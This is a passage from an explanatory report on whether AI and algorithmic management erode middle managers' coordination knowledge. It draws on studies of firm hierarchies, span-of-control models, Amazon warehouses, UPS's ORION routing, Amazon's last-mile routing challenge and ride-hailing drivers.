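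Ewens and Giroud then compared each firm with itself over time and found that firms had fewer layers after adopting AI. The result held for four measures of adoption, but only at the weak 10% significance level. They acknowledge that their tests lack statistical power because the number of layers in a firm rarely changes much. All four measures were also based on the AI skills listed in firms' job advertisements, and a firm that advertises for AI specialists isn't necessarily using AI to coordinate its staff.

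The number of layers is uncertain. The average firm had ten in the October 2025 version, but six in a revised version by Ewens and Giroud, which covers 3,454 firms and 18.1 million employees. The result on AI kept the same direction, but a measure that can change this much is a poor guide to how many managers a firm has lost.

The study also found that firms with more layers fill more posts by promotion and that their employees stay longer, so the average employee has more experience of the firm. A company that removes layers also removes promotions that people were hoping for. Some of them may leave, and the company would then lose the knowledge of people it had meant to keep. This is an inference, because the study compares different firms and does not follow people after a layer is removed.

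The study also contains evidence against the worry about middle managers. In the revised version, flatter firms coped better with COVID-19, which Ewens and Giroud see as a sign of agility. But these may have been different sorts of businesses, with more work that people could do from home. In the earlier version, drug companies, which faced a new and complicated problem, increased their number of layers by about 4% relative to other firms.

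*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025) also links AI to flatter firms. As companies invest in AI, their share of junior workers rises and their shares of middle managers and senior staff fall. Recent studies of generative AI suggest the opposite pattern. One by Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting it cut junior employment by roughly 9–10% within six quarters and left senior employment largely unchanged. The studies may disagree because they cover different kinds of AI. A company could lose coordination knowledge either way, because middle managers have it and junior workers would have learned it.

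Collaboration software provides a cleaner comparison, although it isn't AI. Gulati and colleagues, in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, followed 3,017 US public firms from 2010 to 2019. Some adopted tools such as Jira and Smartsheet, which show team members one another's tasks and deadlines. In the following years, managers' share of the workforce at these firms fell by 3.2% relative to firms that hadn't adopted the tools, equivalent to going from 100 managers to about 97 at a firm of constant size.

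Gulati and colleagues think the tools reduced workers' need for supervision. The firms' advertisements for non-managers put 5–7% more emphasis on skills suited to decentralized work, such as collaborating with colleagues without a manager. If this explanation is right, some coordination knowledge moved from managers to teams rather than being lost. The advertisements for new managers also listed fewer required skills. That might mean managers' jobs had become simpler, but job advertisements leave out much of what a good manager knows.

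### Why total job advertisements don't settle it

Some economists see little effect of AI on hiring so far. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, Liu and Webber (2026) studied online job advertisements between September 2023 and November 2025. They measured AI adoption with a government survey of businesses in 72 industries and, separately, with the AI skills that about a million firms had asked for in earlier advertisements. Neither measure predicted a fall in postings. Taken at face value, one set of estimates implies that AI raised postings in 2025 by between 0.04% and 0.13%, which they treat as zero.

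This is a useful check on claims that AI has already caused a general collapse in hiring, but it provides almost no evidence about middle managers because Liu and Webber counted all advertisements together. If a firm replaced ten advertisements for managers with ten for engineers, its total would not change. They acknowledge that firms may have offset a large fall in some occupations by hiring for others.

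Job advertisements also record hiring, not dismissals. If a company abolishes the job of a regional manager with twenty years' experience, no advertisement disappears, because the company wasn't advertising that job. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, finds little sign that postings fell further in occupations more exposed to AI. That comes closer to the question about managers, but it still can't detect cuts to jobs that people already held.

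### How many people can one manager coordinate?

If AI does take over the routine part of coordination, each manager can look after more people. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks whether this has a limit. Suppose each person who reports to a manager takes up a fraction $c$ of the manager's working time. The span of control can then be at most $1/c$. Farach, an economist at Microsoft, assumes that AI lowers the fraction like this:

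$$c=f+\frac{c_0-f}{1+\gamma K}$$

$c_0$ is the fraction without AI, $K$ is the amount of AI, and $\gamma$ is how well the AI saves managers' time. The floor $f$ is the part that AI can't remove, which represents important decisions that a firm can't easily try out first, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. $c$ never falls below $f$ however much AI the firm buys, so the span never exceeds $1/f$.

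The following numbers are an illustration, not Farach's. Each report takes 10% of a manager's time at first, and the floor is 4%.

| Amount of AI ($\gamma K$) | Time per report | Largest span | Largest span with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7% | 14 | 20 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 | 60 |
| 11 | 4.5% | 22 | 120 |
| Unlimited | 4% | 25 | Unlimited |

With a floor, most of the increase in span comes from the first units of AI. The span doubles by the time $\gamma K$ reaches 5 and then barely rises, whereas it keeps growing if there is no floor.

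Farach's formulas also show that counting layers can understate the loss of managers. If each manager supervises 10 people, a firm with 6,000 workers needs about 667 managers in four layers. If each supervises 25, it needs about 250 managers in three layers. A study that counted layers would report the loss of one layer in four, but the firm would have lost more than 60% of its managers and their knowledge.

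Farach states that the floors are "imposed, not measured". The paper cites a test in which AI models chose correctly in 62.3% of cases when the deciding evidence was already available, but in 21.0% when that evidence would emerge only after much more work. This result makes some kind of floor plausible, but it doesn't show how high the floor is for human managers or whether better AI will lower it. Farach suggests checking whether the time managers spend reviewing decisions for each subordinate stays the same as AI takes over routine work. If a firm hires more managers to widen its coverage, the floor adds to its costs but doesn't stop it from growing.

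The model counts the time routine coordination takes but not what managers learn from it, and this may be its most important omission. In the illustration, a manager with a 40-hour week goes from four hours with each person to about an hour and a half. The lost time is mostly routine calls and updates, which is how the dispatcher heard about the pharmacist's quarrel. A manager who knows less about people may take longer to make each important decision about their work, or may make it badly. The real limit could then be lower than 25. At Meta's ratio of 50 to one, each person could have at most 48 minutes of a manager's week.

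### Flattening too early

Farach's managers don't have to check the AI's own mistakes. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, built a model in which somebody does. Their firm has workers and experts, and the experts stand in for middle managers who handle exceptions and quality. Workers solve the problems they can and take the rest to an expert. In one version of the model, AI does the easiest tasks and the workers check everything it produces. The number of workers per expert is then

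$$s=\frac{1-r+(t_v+h\,t_r)\,r}{(1-x)\,t_c}$$

The AI does a share $r$ of the tasks and gets a share $h$ of those wrong. Checking one of its results takes a worker $t_v$ and redoing a wrong one takes $t_r$, both as fractions of the time needed to do the task by hand. Workers can solve a share $x$ of all problems, and each question they pass up to an expert takes $t_c$ of the expert's time. The formula therefore divides the number of workers the firm needs by the number of experts.

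The next table covers a firm that needed 100 workers before it had AI. It uses values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations ($t_v$ = 0.4, $t_r$ = 0.8 and $t_c$ = 0.5) and assumes that the AI gets a quarter of its tasks wrong.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Problems a worker can solve | Workers | Experts | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 100 | 30 | 3.37 |
| 40% | 48% | 84 | 26 | 3.25 |
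| 80% | 80% | 68 | 10 | 6.80 |

The span first shrinks slightly, because AI removes routine work faster than it removes difficult questions. Later it more than doubles, because by then the firm employs only workers who know enough to check an AI that does most of the job, and they rarely need to ask an expert.

Xu and colleagues conclude that flattening a firm in anticipation of better AI is "counterproductive". The table shows why. Suppose the firm's AI does 40% of the tasks, but the firm has already moved to 6.8 workers per expert because it expects the AI to improve. It would have about 12 experts but need 26, and more than half of the difficult questions would go unanswered because nobody was free.

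With these numbers, the initial dip is tiny, and the firm needs slightly fewer experts even at the start. The warning is stronger in the other three versions of the model, where AI helps workers do their jobs, helps experts do theirs, or answers workers' questions before an expert does. In those versions, the firm first hires workers who know less. They pass more problems up to the experts, who become busier before AI eventually reduces their workload.

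Xu and colleagues assume, but don't test, that people can only check work they understand, which is the third of the four links in the argument about oversight. Their main model also makes knowledge easier to keep than it is in practice. In the model, experts know everything and never forget it, and the firm can hire workers with exactly the knowledge it wants, even though no real outsider would already know which of a company's drivers to believe.

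### What can be inferred about knowledge

Most of this research measures layers, pay or performance, so it can't show how much coordination knowledge companies have lost, but it does help show when a loss is likely. The retailer's stores could arrange cover among themselves because their managers already knew enough to do it. The financial services company closed its area offices without finding out what the branches relied on them for. How much knowledge an organization loses by removing a manager depends on how much of it the manager's colleagues also have, which an organization chart doesn't show.

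Block's plan could also make mistakes harder to catch. In an ordinary hierarchy, an executive can compare a project's reported figures with what its manager says. If everybody relies on one company world model for their picture of the business, a mistake in it reaches everybody, and fewer people have a separate source to check it against. For example, a team that marks its tasks as finished too early could mislead the whole company. An auditor could still find the mistake by talking to the team, but somebody would have to suspect it first.

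Taking over from the AI system would be harder, because a company can't buy knowledge of its own people from consultants. The former managers could supply some of it if they were willing to return, but less each year as staff and customers changed.

A company could learn much of what it would lose before dismissing anyone. The retailer in Kettley's study tested its new structure for a year. A firm planning to remove a layer of managers could do the same at a few sites, keep the old managers available, and count how often people phone them with a question that neither the software nor anyone else can answer. Ride-hailing companies never had dispatchers to dismiss, and warehouses managed by algorithms have mostly kept their supervisors, so the question for warehouses is what those supervisors still know.

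## What do supervisors still know in warehouses and delivery networks run by algorithms?

In an online retailer's warehouse, software decides who fetches which item and in what order, and times every step. These warehouses still employ shift managers. Researchers have interviewed some of these managers and many of their workers, mostly to study control and resistance. The researchers did not test what managers know, but the interviews contain a good deal about that knowledge and when managers are free to use it.

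### How the software runs a shift

Nataraj, Taylor and Briken (2025), in *Technology and the Labour Process*, followed goods through e-commerce warehouses in Bangalore, India. They interviewed 74 people, and one of the researchers worked for six weeks as a picker at an Amazon warehouse. When goods arrive, workers give each item a barcode. A stower scans a storage bin, scans the item, puts it in the bin and scans the bin again, so the warehouse system records exactly where the item is. When a customer orders the item, a picker fetches it from that bin, puts it in a crate and drops the crate on a conveyor belt to the packers.

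The same scans also measure the workers. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 workers from 16 Amazon warehouses in the United States and studied three of their online communities. The system counts how many items each person handles in an hour, which workers call their "rate". According to the online discussions, a new picker has to handle about 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season, or one about every nine seconds. If a worker scans nothing for more than three to five minutes, the system records "time off task" and the worker has to explain the gap to a manager. One worker said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

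Supervisors could never have done some of this coordination themselves. A manager at an Amazon warehouse in Poland said it received three to six million items a week, and nobody can remember where that many things are. If the location records disappeared, even an experienced manager could not take over the picking by hand, but the company would not have lost human expertise, because no human ever had it. A supervisor can know about the people, the equipment, the likely demand and how the records can be misleading.

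### What the scans leave out

A gap between two scans looks the same in the data whether the worker was hiding in the restroom or the conveyor had stopped. Scanners also log people out unexpectedly. The manager asks what happened, then clears the record or gives a warning. Cheon and Erickson call the manager a "context prober" because the manager checks whether an odd number has an ordinary explanation. They place these warehouses at the conditional level of Wood's scale, where the system does most of the managing but people still step in.

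Some jobs produce no scans, such as carrying empty crates, restocking packing stations and teaching newcomers. Somebody has to enter this work by hand, or the system will show a busy person as idle.

Workers also distort the data on purpose. A picker who gets a route with widely scattered items can log out for five minutes until the system gives it to someone else, then log back in to a better one. One worker printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them in one place instead of walking to each shelf. Another, with ten copies of a book to shelve, scanned one copy ten times and shelved them all together. A manager who knows these tricks can tell what an unusually good rate might mean, while an auditor with only the records would probably conclude that the worker was excellent.

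But managers' corrections aren't always improvements. One worker said that managers edited time records to hide hours that would have made their department look unproductive. Anyone who later used the edited records to judge the system would have to separate the edits that fixed mistakes from those that hid them.

Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers, so their study is clearer about managers' power to correct the data than about what managers know. A manager who clears a worker's record may have seen the conveyor stop, or may simply like the worker. Several workers thought it helped to be on good terms with managers.

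Two workers who had helped run parts of a warehouse described losing touch with the people there. One tried to vary her pickers' tasks, but on busy days she sent someone to pick for ten hours and forgot even to say hello. The other could see from the data that people picked 10% more slowly in a certain aisle, but he realized he had stopped caring who they were. Both could have walked over and asked, unlike a dispatcher whose drivers have stopped phoning, but with the data in front of them they had little reason to.

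### Rain in Germany

*The Algorithm's Middlemen* describes the managers' side, based on interviews with 26 middle managers at Amazon's Polish warehouses, 14 in 2018–2019 and 12 in 2023–2025. They held positions at three levels, from entry-level area managers to operations managers who oversee shifts and departments. The researchers recruited this convenience sample through informal networks and referrals, and the paper acknowledges that unhappy managers may be over-represented. The researchers also looked for people who contradicted the general picture, and checked the accounts against company documents and dashboards.

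Amazon produces its forecasts and performance measures centrally. The managers said they still decided on leave and overtime, called in agency workers, chose who did which job and judged workers' explanations. Almost all of them doubted the forecasts. One described three or four systems for predicting deliveries that "don't exactly 'see' each other", and said he might as well use a crystal ball. Some kept their own calculations in private spreadsheets.

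The Polish warehouses often serve German customers. One operations manager said that when it rained for weeks in Germany in summer, everyone knew to call the agencies and prepare overtime because Germans would start ordering. He couldn't understand why the data team in Seattle had not made the connection. Another manager put the forecast error at 40 or 50%, and his team adjusted leave and overtime to compensate without telling senior managers.

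An error of that size changes how many workers a shift needs. Suppose the system forecasts 100,000 items for a shift and each picker handles 200 an hour for eight hours. The manager plans for 63 pickers. If the real number is 140,000, the manager needs 88 and has to find the other 25 before the shift starts.

This is coordination knowledge of the kind the dispatcher has, and some of it is surely real. The researchers did not compare the managers' predictions with actual orders, though, so it is hard to say how much. People remember the wet summer when they were right better than the one when they were wrong. The forecasts from Seattle may also have already accounted for the weather. A fair test would be to record the managers' and the system's forecasts each week and compare both with actual orders a few months later.

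The managers also softened the system's reports on workers. One preferred to ask slow workers whether something had broken down rather than quote their rates. Another discounted a bad report if the worker's computer had failed. A third kept older workers away from a scanner whose text was too small for them to read easily. At evaluations, managers used the company's "Leadership Principles" to defend workers with poor numbers. One manager said the extra work and explaining made this unsustainable.

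The managers felt unable to criticize the system openly. One asked two or three questions at an international meeting and got a reprimand the next day for making his site look bad. He noticed that French and British colleagues could say openly that something couldn't be done. Another manager had learned to keep quiet in meetings because raising problems only made enemies.

This secrecy makes the system look better than it is. If a forecast is too low and a manager quietly arranges overtime, the parcels leave on time and head office sees a plan that worked. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* argues that such repairs make the system seem more reliable. Head office could still find the error by comparing its forecast with the orders, but on-time deliveries give it little reason to look. Rohde warned that good software output can hide a loss of human ability, but here the managers' skill hides the software's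 faults. A company that trusted its own figures might then decide it no longer needed the managers.

### Hollowed out or still needed?

In Craig Gent's research, managers withdrew from the shop floor as algorithms took over decisions, and lost authority as a result. Cheon and Erickson contrast this with the American warehouses they studied, where managers were everywhere and workers saw them as the only unpredictable part of the system. Nataraj and colleagues likewise found direct human supervision alongside digital control in India.

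*Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024) reports case studies from logistics and healthcare for the JRC and the International Labour Organization. In logistics, workers had less discretion than before, but people still made many of the decisions. In Italy and France, the technology often created new roles and had no direct effect on the hierarchy. Rani and colleagues treat their findings on job quality in those two countries as inconclusive, partly because supervisors were present during interviews. An unchanged hierarchy is also weak evidence that supervisors have kept their knowledge, since they can hold the same position while understanding less of the work.

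The studies disagree partly because they asked different people. A manager who can clear twenty unexplained minutes from a worker's record has power over that worker, but may be unable to change a forecast that is wrong by half. So the American workers, who said managers matter a great deal, and the Polish managers, who said they have little say, could both be right. *Lost in Automation* (2025) is better designed to sort this out because it draws on 51 interviews with both middle managers and workers, at three Spanish dark stores (shops that fill online orders and admit no customers). But it studies social relations at work, so it doesn't test managers' knowledge either.

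A third possibility is that the knowledge moves to head office. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied a case of this at a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees. The company measured manual work by having some workers wear sensors for two weeks at a time. An algorithm classified their movements as walking, bending, lifting and so on, and the software then produced maps and figures showing where people waited or walked too far.

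The software could not identify problems or recommend fixes. Before each measurement, engineers from head office visited the site and talked to shift leaders and workers, and they often had a theory about the problem before they saw any data. Afterwards, one engineer searched about 500 charts for anomalies, and local managers checked whether the proposed changes made sense. Krzywdzinski and colleagues therefore think conventional companies can automate managers' decisions only within narrow limits.

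Once the engineers had the data, however, they stopped involving the workers. The firm held no workshops where workers could help solve the problems they had pointed out, and some workers called themselves "lab rats". Knowledge of how the sites worked became concentrated at headquarters, much as Taylor had moved it into the planning office. The engineers did at least learn about the work by observing it in person, as Taylor had. If the sensors failed, the company would still have people who understood its processes, but fewer of them would be on the shop floor.

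This case is only indirect evidence about coordination, because the system analyzed the work but did not assign it. The firm's works council, which represents employees, had secured an agreement that participation was voluntary and that nobody would use the data to monitor individuals. A company without such an agreement could use the same technology differently.

### UPS and its drivers

Delivery also takes coordination, since somebody has to decide the order of the stops. A route with 120 stops can be ordered in roughly 7 × 10¹⁹⁸ ways. UPS, the American parcel company, used to rely heavily on experience to choose among them. A UPS staff article, *Why UPS drivers don't turn left and you probably shouldn't either*, explains that most UPS managers were former drivers who had driven the routes themselves. The managers used maps to plan routes as right-hand loops, because waiting to turn left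 wastes time and fuel.

An older software tool gave UPS drivers a general route and left them plenty of room for judgment. Its successor, ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), is more exacting and often counterintuitive, according to *The Astronomical Math Behind UPS' New Tool to Deliver Packages Faster*, an article reposted by Teamsters for a Democratic Union. The mapping company HERE reports that for Jack Levis, who led the project, the hardest part was getting the software to reason as a driver would. Levis told Esri, another mapping company, that getting drivers to use ORION took about twice the effort of building it.

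UPS used its drivers' knowledge to improve its routing software, ORION. Transport Topics' *UPS Debuts Route-Optimization Software Orion* reports that the company challenged senior drivers to beat the computer's routes. Harvard D3's *UPS driving performance by optimizing driver behavior* adds that when drivers left the recommended route, UPS asked them why, and used the answer to refine the algorithm if it led to a faster route. These answers are a better record than most of the planners described earlier left, because they include the drivers' reasons. But UPS used only the reasons that saved time, so it would not refine ORION to account for a driver who takes a longer route, perhaps rightly, so that a shop owner can sign for a parcel in person.

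The drivers' own routes were longer than necessary. Predictive Analytics World reported that ORION cut seven to eight miles from each route where UPS introduced it, even though some drivers had been running their routes for 25 years. One driver said in a UPS statement that ORION gave him options he would never have thought of. Judged by miles driven, part of what looked like route knowledge was therefore habit.

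However, someone who rode along on a UPS route told Rebellion Research, an investment firm's blog, about a driver who ignored ORION completely. He knew which neighborhoods would be busy and who was likely to be home to sign. His route normally took him six or seven hours, but a substitute who followed ORION for a day took eight, with fewer stops. This is one anecdote, and the substitute may have been slower for other reasons. It also doesn't contradict the company's average, since a driver can cover more miles in less time. And ORION gave the substitute, who was unsure how the route had changed, a plan to follow.

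UPS doesn't treat ORION's routes as perfect. Transport Topics, in *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, reported that the company still encouraged drivers to use their own judgment. That leaves a supervisor with the job of deciding which departures were sensible. A student project at MIT CTL (2018), MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics, proposed ways to measure them. The simplest is

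$$\text{sequence deviation}=\frac{\text{planned moves the driver did not make}}{\text{all planned moves}}$$

where a move is a trip from one stop directly to the next. Distance deviation is the actual distance divided by the planned distance, minus one.

Suppose a planned route runs 20 miles from the depot to stops A, B, C and D and back. The driver visits C before B and drives 22 miles. She follows only two of the five planned legs, so the sequence deviation is 60%, while the distance deviation is 10%. Neither number shows whether she swapped the stops because a mechanic at C was waiting for a part or because she wanted lunch nearby. A supervisor who used to drive the route might guess correctly, but anyone else would have to ask the driver.

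### Learning from six thousand routes

In 2021, Amazon and MIT CTL launched the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge to capture such knowledge from completed routes, without asking the drivers. Amazon published the routes and invited researchers to write programs that would put the stops in the order an experienced driver would choose. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) uses the same data, with 6,112 routes for training and 3,072 for testing. The drivers' routes differed systematically from the quickest ones.

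*Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) describes getting drivers to write down their rules as "an insurmountable task". *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) similarly notes that drivers' knowledge of local conditions is hard to build into ordinary route planning.

*Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, that divides the routing problem into two parts.

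1. The program groups the stops into zones of a few stops each. From past routes it learns how likely drivers are to go to each zone next, given where they have already been, and it uses these probabilities to build a plausible order of zones.
2. Within each zone, a standard route-planning program finds an efficient order for the stops. The drivers' habits play no part in this step.

The method scored 0.0374 on the challenge's measure of how far routes differ from the drivers', where zero is a perfect match. This score was comparable to those of the top three teams. So a program can recover much of the order in which experienced drivers cover a city without anyone explaining that order.

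The division into zones determines what the program keeps of the dispatcher's knowledge. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) found it feasible to learn recurring patterns for zones but not for single stops. This makes sense, because a van visits the same neighborhoods every week while the houses usually change. Yet much of the dispatcher's most useful knowledge concerns single stops. A program that learned her drivers' zones would put the market square before the industrial estate, but within the square it would take the shortest path and treat the pharmacist like any other address.

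The program also learns what drivers do without learning why. For example, drivers leaving one zone might go straight to the high street five days out of six, but go somewhere else first on the sixth because they know market stalls block the street until noon. The program learns that the high street is usually next. If the council moves the market to Tuesday, the drivers will change their order that week, but the program needs new routes that show the change. If the company now expects drivers to follow the program, those routes may never appear. Capturing drivers' knowledge in this way works best while they are still free to ignore its routes.

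*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) points out another weakness of imitation. The challenge left out the total cost of the route, one of a delivery company's main concerns, so a program can match the drivers closely and still produce an expensive route. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* helps somewhat, because its method produces decision rules that people can read. An experienced driver could judge whether such a rule still makes sense, but a company without experienced drivers would have nobody to check it.

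### Discretion and knowledge

A supervisor may follow the system because they are no longer free to act on their own judgment, or because they have lost that judgment even though they are still free to act. An outsider may not be able to tell which is the case. The table gives an example of each.

| | Free to act | Not free to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge** | A UPS driver leaves the route because she knows a customer will be out | A manager expects a flood of orders but dares not challenge the forecast |
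| **Lacks the knowledge** | A new manager clears a worker's record without knowing whether the conveyor stopped | A newcomer follows the plan and has no idea that it is wrong |

The two cases need different remedies. If a company allows the silent manager to speak, it can use that manager's knowledge at once, but giving the new manager more authority would only produce more uninformed decisions.

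Most of the warehouse evidence fits the top row. Amazon's Polish managers had officially lost their discretion over forecasts but unofficially kept some of it, along with the knowledge to use it. The clearest signs of lost knowledge are much weaker. Two American workers stopped seeing the people behind the numbers, and engineers left the German workers out of solving problems. Even in these cases, nobody showed that a supervisor had lost an ability they once had.

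This counts against the simplest version of the claim that delegation erodes expertise. Software had assigned and timed the work in these warehouses for years, and managers still had knowledge that the software lacked. But the interviews are better for finding knowledge than for finding gaps in it. A manager can describe the spreadsheet she keeps, but she can't report a link between rain and orders that she has never noticed.

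Unofficial knowledge is also of limited use for oversight. It helps managers override the system, as the Polish managers in effect did whenever they arranged overtime against the plan, but it does little for an audit, because the auditor sees neither the original mistake nor the correction. Experiments can test whether such overrides improve results by comparing a person's decision with the system's on the same case. Managers who lose discretion may also lose knowledge later. A manager who isn't allowed to act on her own forecast has little reason to make one, and if she doesn't make one, she won't find out when she is wrong.

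### When the experienced managers leave

At UPS, the managers in the staff article had driven routes and worked out the right-hand loops before ORION existed. Drivers promoted since then have usually followed a sequence the software proposed. They will still know the streets, customers and loading docks, and may well be able to spot a bad route, but they have had less practice building routes themselves, which UPS would need them to do if ORION stopped working. This is a prediction based on how people learn, since no study has compared the two generations of managers.

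The Polish managers' experience makes the prediction less certain. All but one of the 26 had been with Amazon for less than five years when the researchers interviewed them. Amazon already ran on forecasts and scanners when they joined, so they must have learned most of what they knew about its orders and its systems' faults while the software was running. They learned it because the forecasts were often wrong and somebody had to find the extra pickers, much as Noble's machinists kept their skill because the machines made mistakes. If Amazon's forecasts improve, future managers will have fewer shortfalls to learn from.

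High turnover makes what supervisors learn go out of date quickly. One area manager had joined a team of about ten and was the only one left. Amazon had laid off the manager's boss and then the boss's replacement, and nobody had replaced the last two people at the middle level after they left. Workers change quickly too. Almost three-quarters of the people Nataraj and colleagues interviewed in India had been in their jobs continuously for less than a year. A supervisor there who knows which people work well together will need to relearn most of it by next year.

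Secrecy adds to the problem, because a company can't teach new managers to make corrections it doesn't know are needed. The Kongsberg factory kept its operators' corrected programs for the next person to use, but in the Polish warehouses the better forecast may be in a private spreadsheet. When the spreadsheet's owner leaves, the successor gets the official forecast with its errors uncorrected.

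## Who holds the dispatcher's knowledge in ride-hailing?

The Polish warehouse managers could correct the forecast in a private spreadsheet, but Uber and Lyft, the two largest American ride-hailing companies, have no shift managers between the software and the drivers. They started without dispatchers, so they had no dispatchers' knowledge to lose. They may still lack that knowledge, unless their drivers or engineers supply it.

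### From the request to the deactivation

Suppose a man phones a small taxi firm from a hospital and asks for a ride home. The dispatcher asks which entrance he is at, because drivers keep going to the wrong one, and whether he has a wheelchair. She sends a driver who is good at helping people into the car instead of the nearest one. The meter sets the fare. If the man complains, he speaks to someone who has known the driver for years and will probably talk to the driver before deciding what to do.

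Two early studies describe how Uber and Lyft handled the same steps. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) draws on driver forums, company announcements, and interviews with 21 drivers and 12 passengers in the United States. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) draws on interviews with seven drivers and about 1,350 items collected over nine months from five Uber driver forums. The companies have since changed many details, especially how they set fares.

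When a passenger requested a ride in the app, the software offered it to a driver, usually the closest. Other factors also affected the choice, including how long the driver had been logged in, but neither company published the full rule. The driver saw the passenger's name, picture, rating and location, but not the destination or the fare, and had about 15 seconds to accept. The fare was a standard rate per mile and minute, which rose automatically when an area had more requests than cars. Drivers saw the areas with this "surge pricing" in color on a map.

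Passengers rated drivers from one to five stars after each ride. Uber averaged the ratings from a driver's last 500 rated trips, and a driver generally needed an average of about 4.6 to stay on the app. Rosenblat and Stark describe passengers as acting like middle managers, since nobody else assessed the work. Drivers who had low ratings or turned down too many requests risked losing access to the app, called "deactivation". In *The Future of Work*, an article for Pacific Standard, Rosenblat notes that semi-automated messages had replaced managers who listen to drivers.

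The comparison may be too favorable to taxi firms, because these studies contain very little evidence about taxi dispatching. The best evidence comes from a driver in Lee and colleagues' study who also drove a Yellow Cab. His taxi system showed him all the incoming requests and let him choose. He knew which areas produced airport trips at around four o'clock on a Thursday, and when he tired of one part of town he took a distant job that would bring him back through another. He held much of the coordination knowledge himself, and the taxi system let him use it. With Uber and Lyft he could still wait in the right area, but he often got requests from outside it.

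### Automation by omission

Vertesi and Enriquez (2025), in *The Ghost of Middle Management*, asked what happens to a manager's work in a company that never had the manager. They describe "automation by omission", in which the company automates the tasks that are easy to compute, such as matching drivers with passengers and tracking their progress, and leaves out "situated" management. Situated management means noticing what is happening locally and using judgment to deal with it. Drivers do this necessary work without pay.

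They see this as the end of a long history. American firms had 18 administrators for every 100 workers in 1929 and 30 by 1970. In the 1990s investors pushed companies to cut management, and the remaining staff had to do more of the coordination. Ride-hailing companies had this flat structure from the start. But their software checks whether drivers follow instructions, much as an old-fashioned factory manager would. Drivers therefore have to improvise like managers, even though the app can penalize them for departing from the plan.

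Enriquez interviewed forty people in 2019, nearly all of them drivers for Uber, Lyft or Amazon Flex, whose drivers deliver parcels in their own cars. The table shows the work they took on.

| Managerial task | How drivers did it |
|---|---|
| Scheduling | They tracked fuel, mileage and income to decide when to work. One spent four or five hours every morning trying to book a delivery shift. |
| Equipment | They weighed car rental, repairs and insurance against a week's likely earnings. |
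| Training | They found the companies' videos and tips vague or obvious, so they taught one another in online groups. |
| Handling failures | They guided colleagues whose maps had stopped working, and passed on the number of a support agent who gave useful answers. |
| Keeping records | They took screenshots to prove deliveries in places with no phone signal. |

Some drivers paid outside firms to book shifts for them automatically. In effect they were hiring their own middle managers.

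Vertesi and Enriquez also mention a driver's decision to go around a washed-out bridge. The detour helps the company, but the driver could miss a deadline or be penalized for leaving the route. At the parcel depot, the dispatcher deals with a closed bridge once, for all twelve vans. If the map doesn't show the closure, ride-hailing drivers may each have to discover it.

The interviews illustrate this argument but don't test it, as Vertesi and Enriquez acknowledge. Enriquez recruited interviewees through advertisements, on a New York street corner where day laborers look for work, and through a website for people receiving food benefits. Nobody measured how many hours the extra tasks took. Vertesi and Enriquez also had no access to the software's designers, so they can't tell whether the companies left these tasks out on purpose or never thought of them.

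Vertesi and Enriquez note that taxi work had little central coordination before the apps, and many taxi drivers have long paid for their own fuel and guessed where the next fare would be. So some of the tasks in the table were never a dispatcher's job. The argument is more convincing for training newcomers and helping drivers in trouble, which a taxi office could plausibly have done by radio.

### What drivers learn, and what they get wrong

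Drivers learn a lot about the software by using it. Lee and colleagues interviewed a Lyft driver who knew that the app searched for passengers over a wider area the longer a driver had been waiting. He switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Other drivers wanted a break without losing a guaranteed hourly payment, so they parked between other ride-hailing cars, where they were unlikely to be the closest driver to any passenger.

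*Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) sorts such tactics into guessing, resisting, switching and gaming the system. *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021) also draws on interviews with Uber executives and engineers. It separates matching, in which software pairs drivers with passengers, from control, in which software monitors and directs drivers. Taxi dispatchers did some of both, but drivers could argue with them about either.

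Drivers who can't get an explanation of the software's decisions have to work one out themselves. Möhlmann, Alves de Lima Salge and Marabelli (2023), in *Algorithm Sensemaking*, describe a process in which, roughly, drivers try something, watch the result, settle on an explanation, and remember it for next time.

Drivers' explanations for the requests they get can easily be wrong. Lyft drivers who didn't know about the widening search area thought that distant requests were errors, or that the app gave nearby passengers to drivers with higher ratings. Another driver saw three cars next to a passenger who was more than ten minutes away, and assumed the system had misread the GPS. He may have been right, but he couldn't have confirmed it from the app.

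Trial and error is a poor guide here because each driver sees so few cases. Suppose one request in twenty is a distant one, and a driver tries a useless trick for avoiding them. He has a 60% chance of getting no distant requests in his next ten, and may then recommend the trick on the forum. A dispatcher who sends the wrong driver to the pharmacy gets much better feedback, since the pharmacist will probably ring her.

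The forums worked well for some questions. One new driver with a rating of 4.63 after 38 rides asked how to improve it and got about 50 comments within two hours. Others who had asked such questions often reported that the advice had worked. When drivers asked why the app had sent them across the city, however, they got sympathy and jokes, because nobody knew. Company representatives occasionally answered, but newer posts soon buried their replies.

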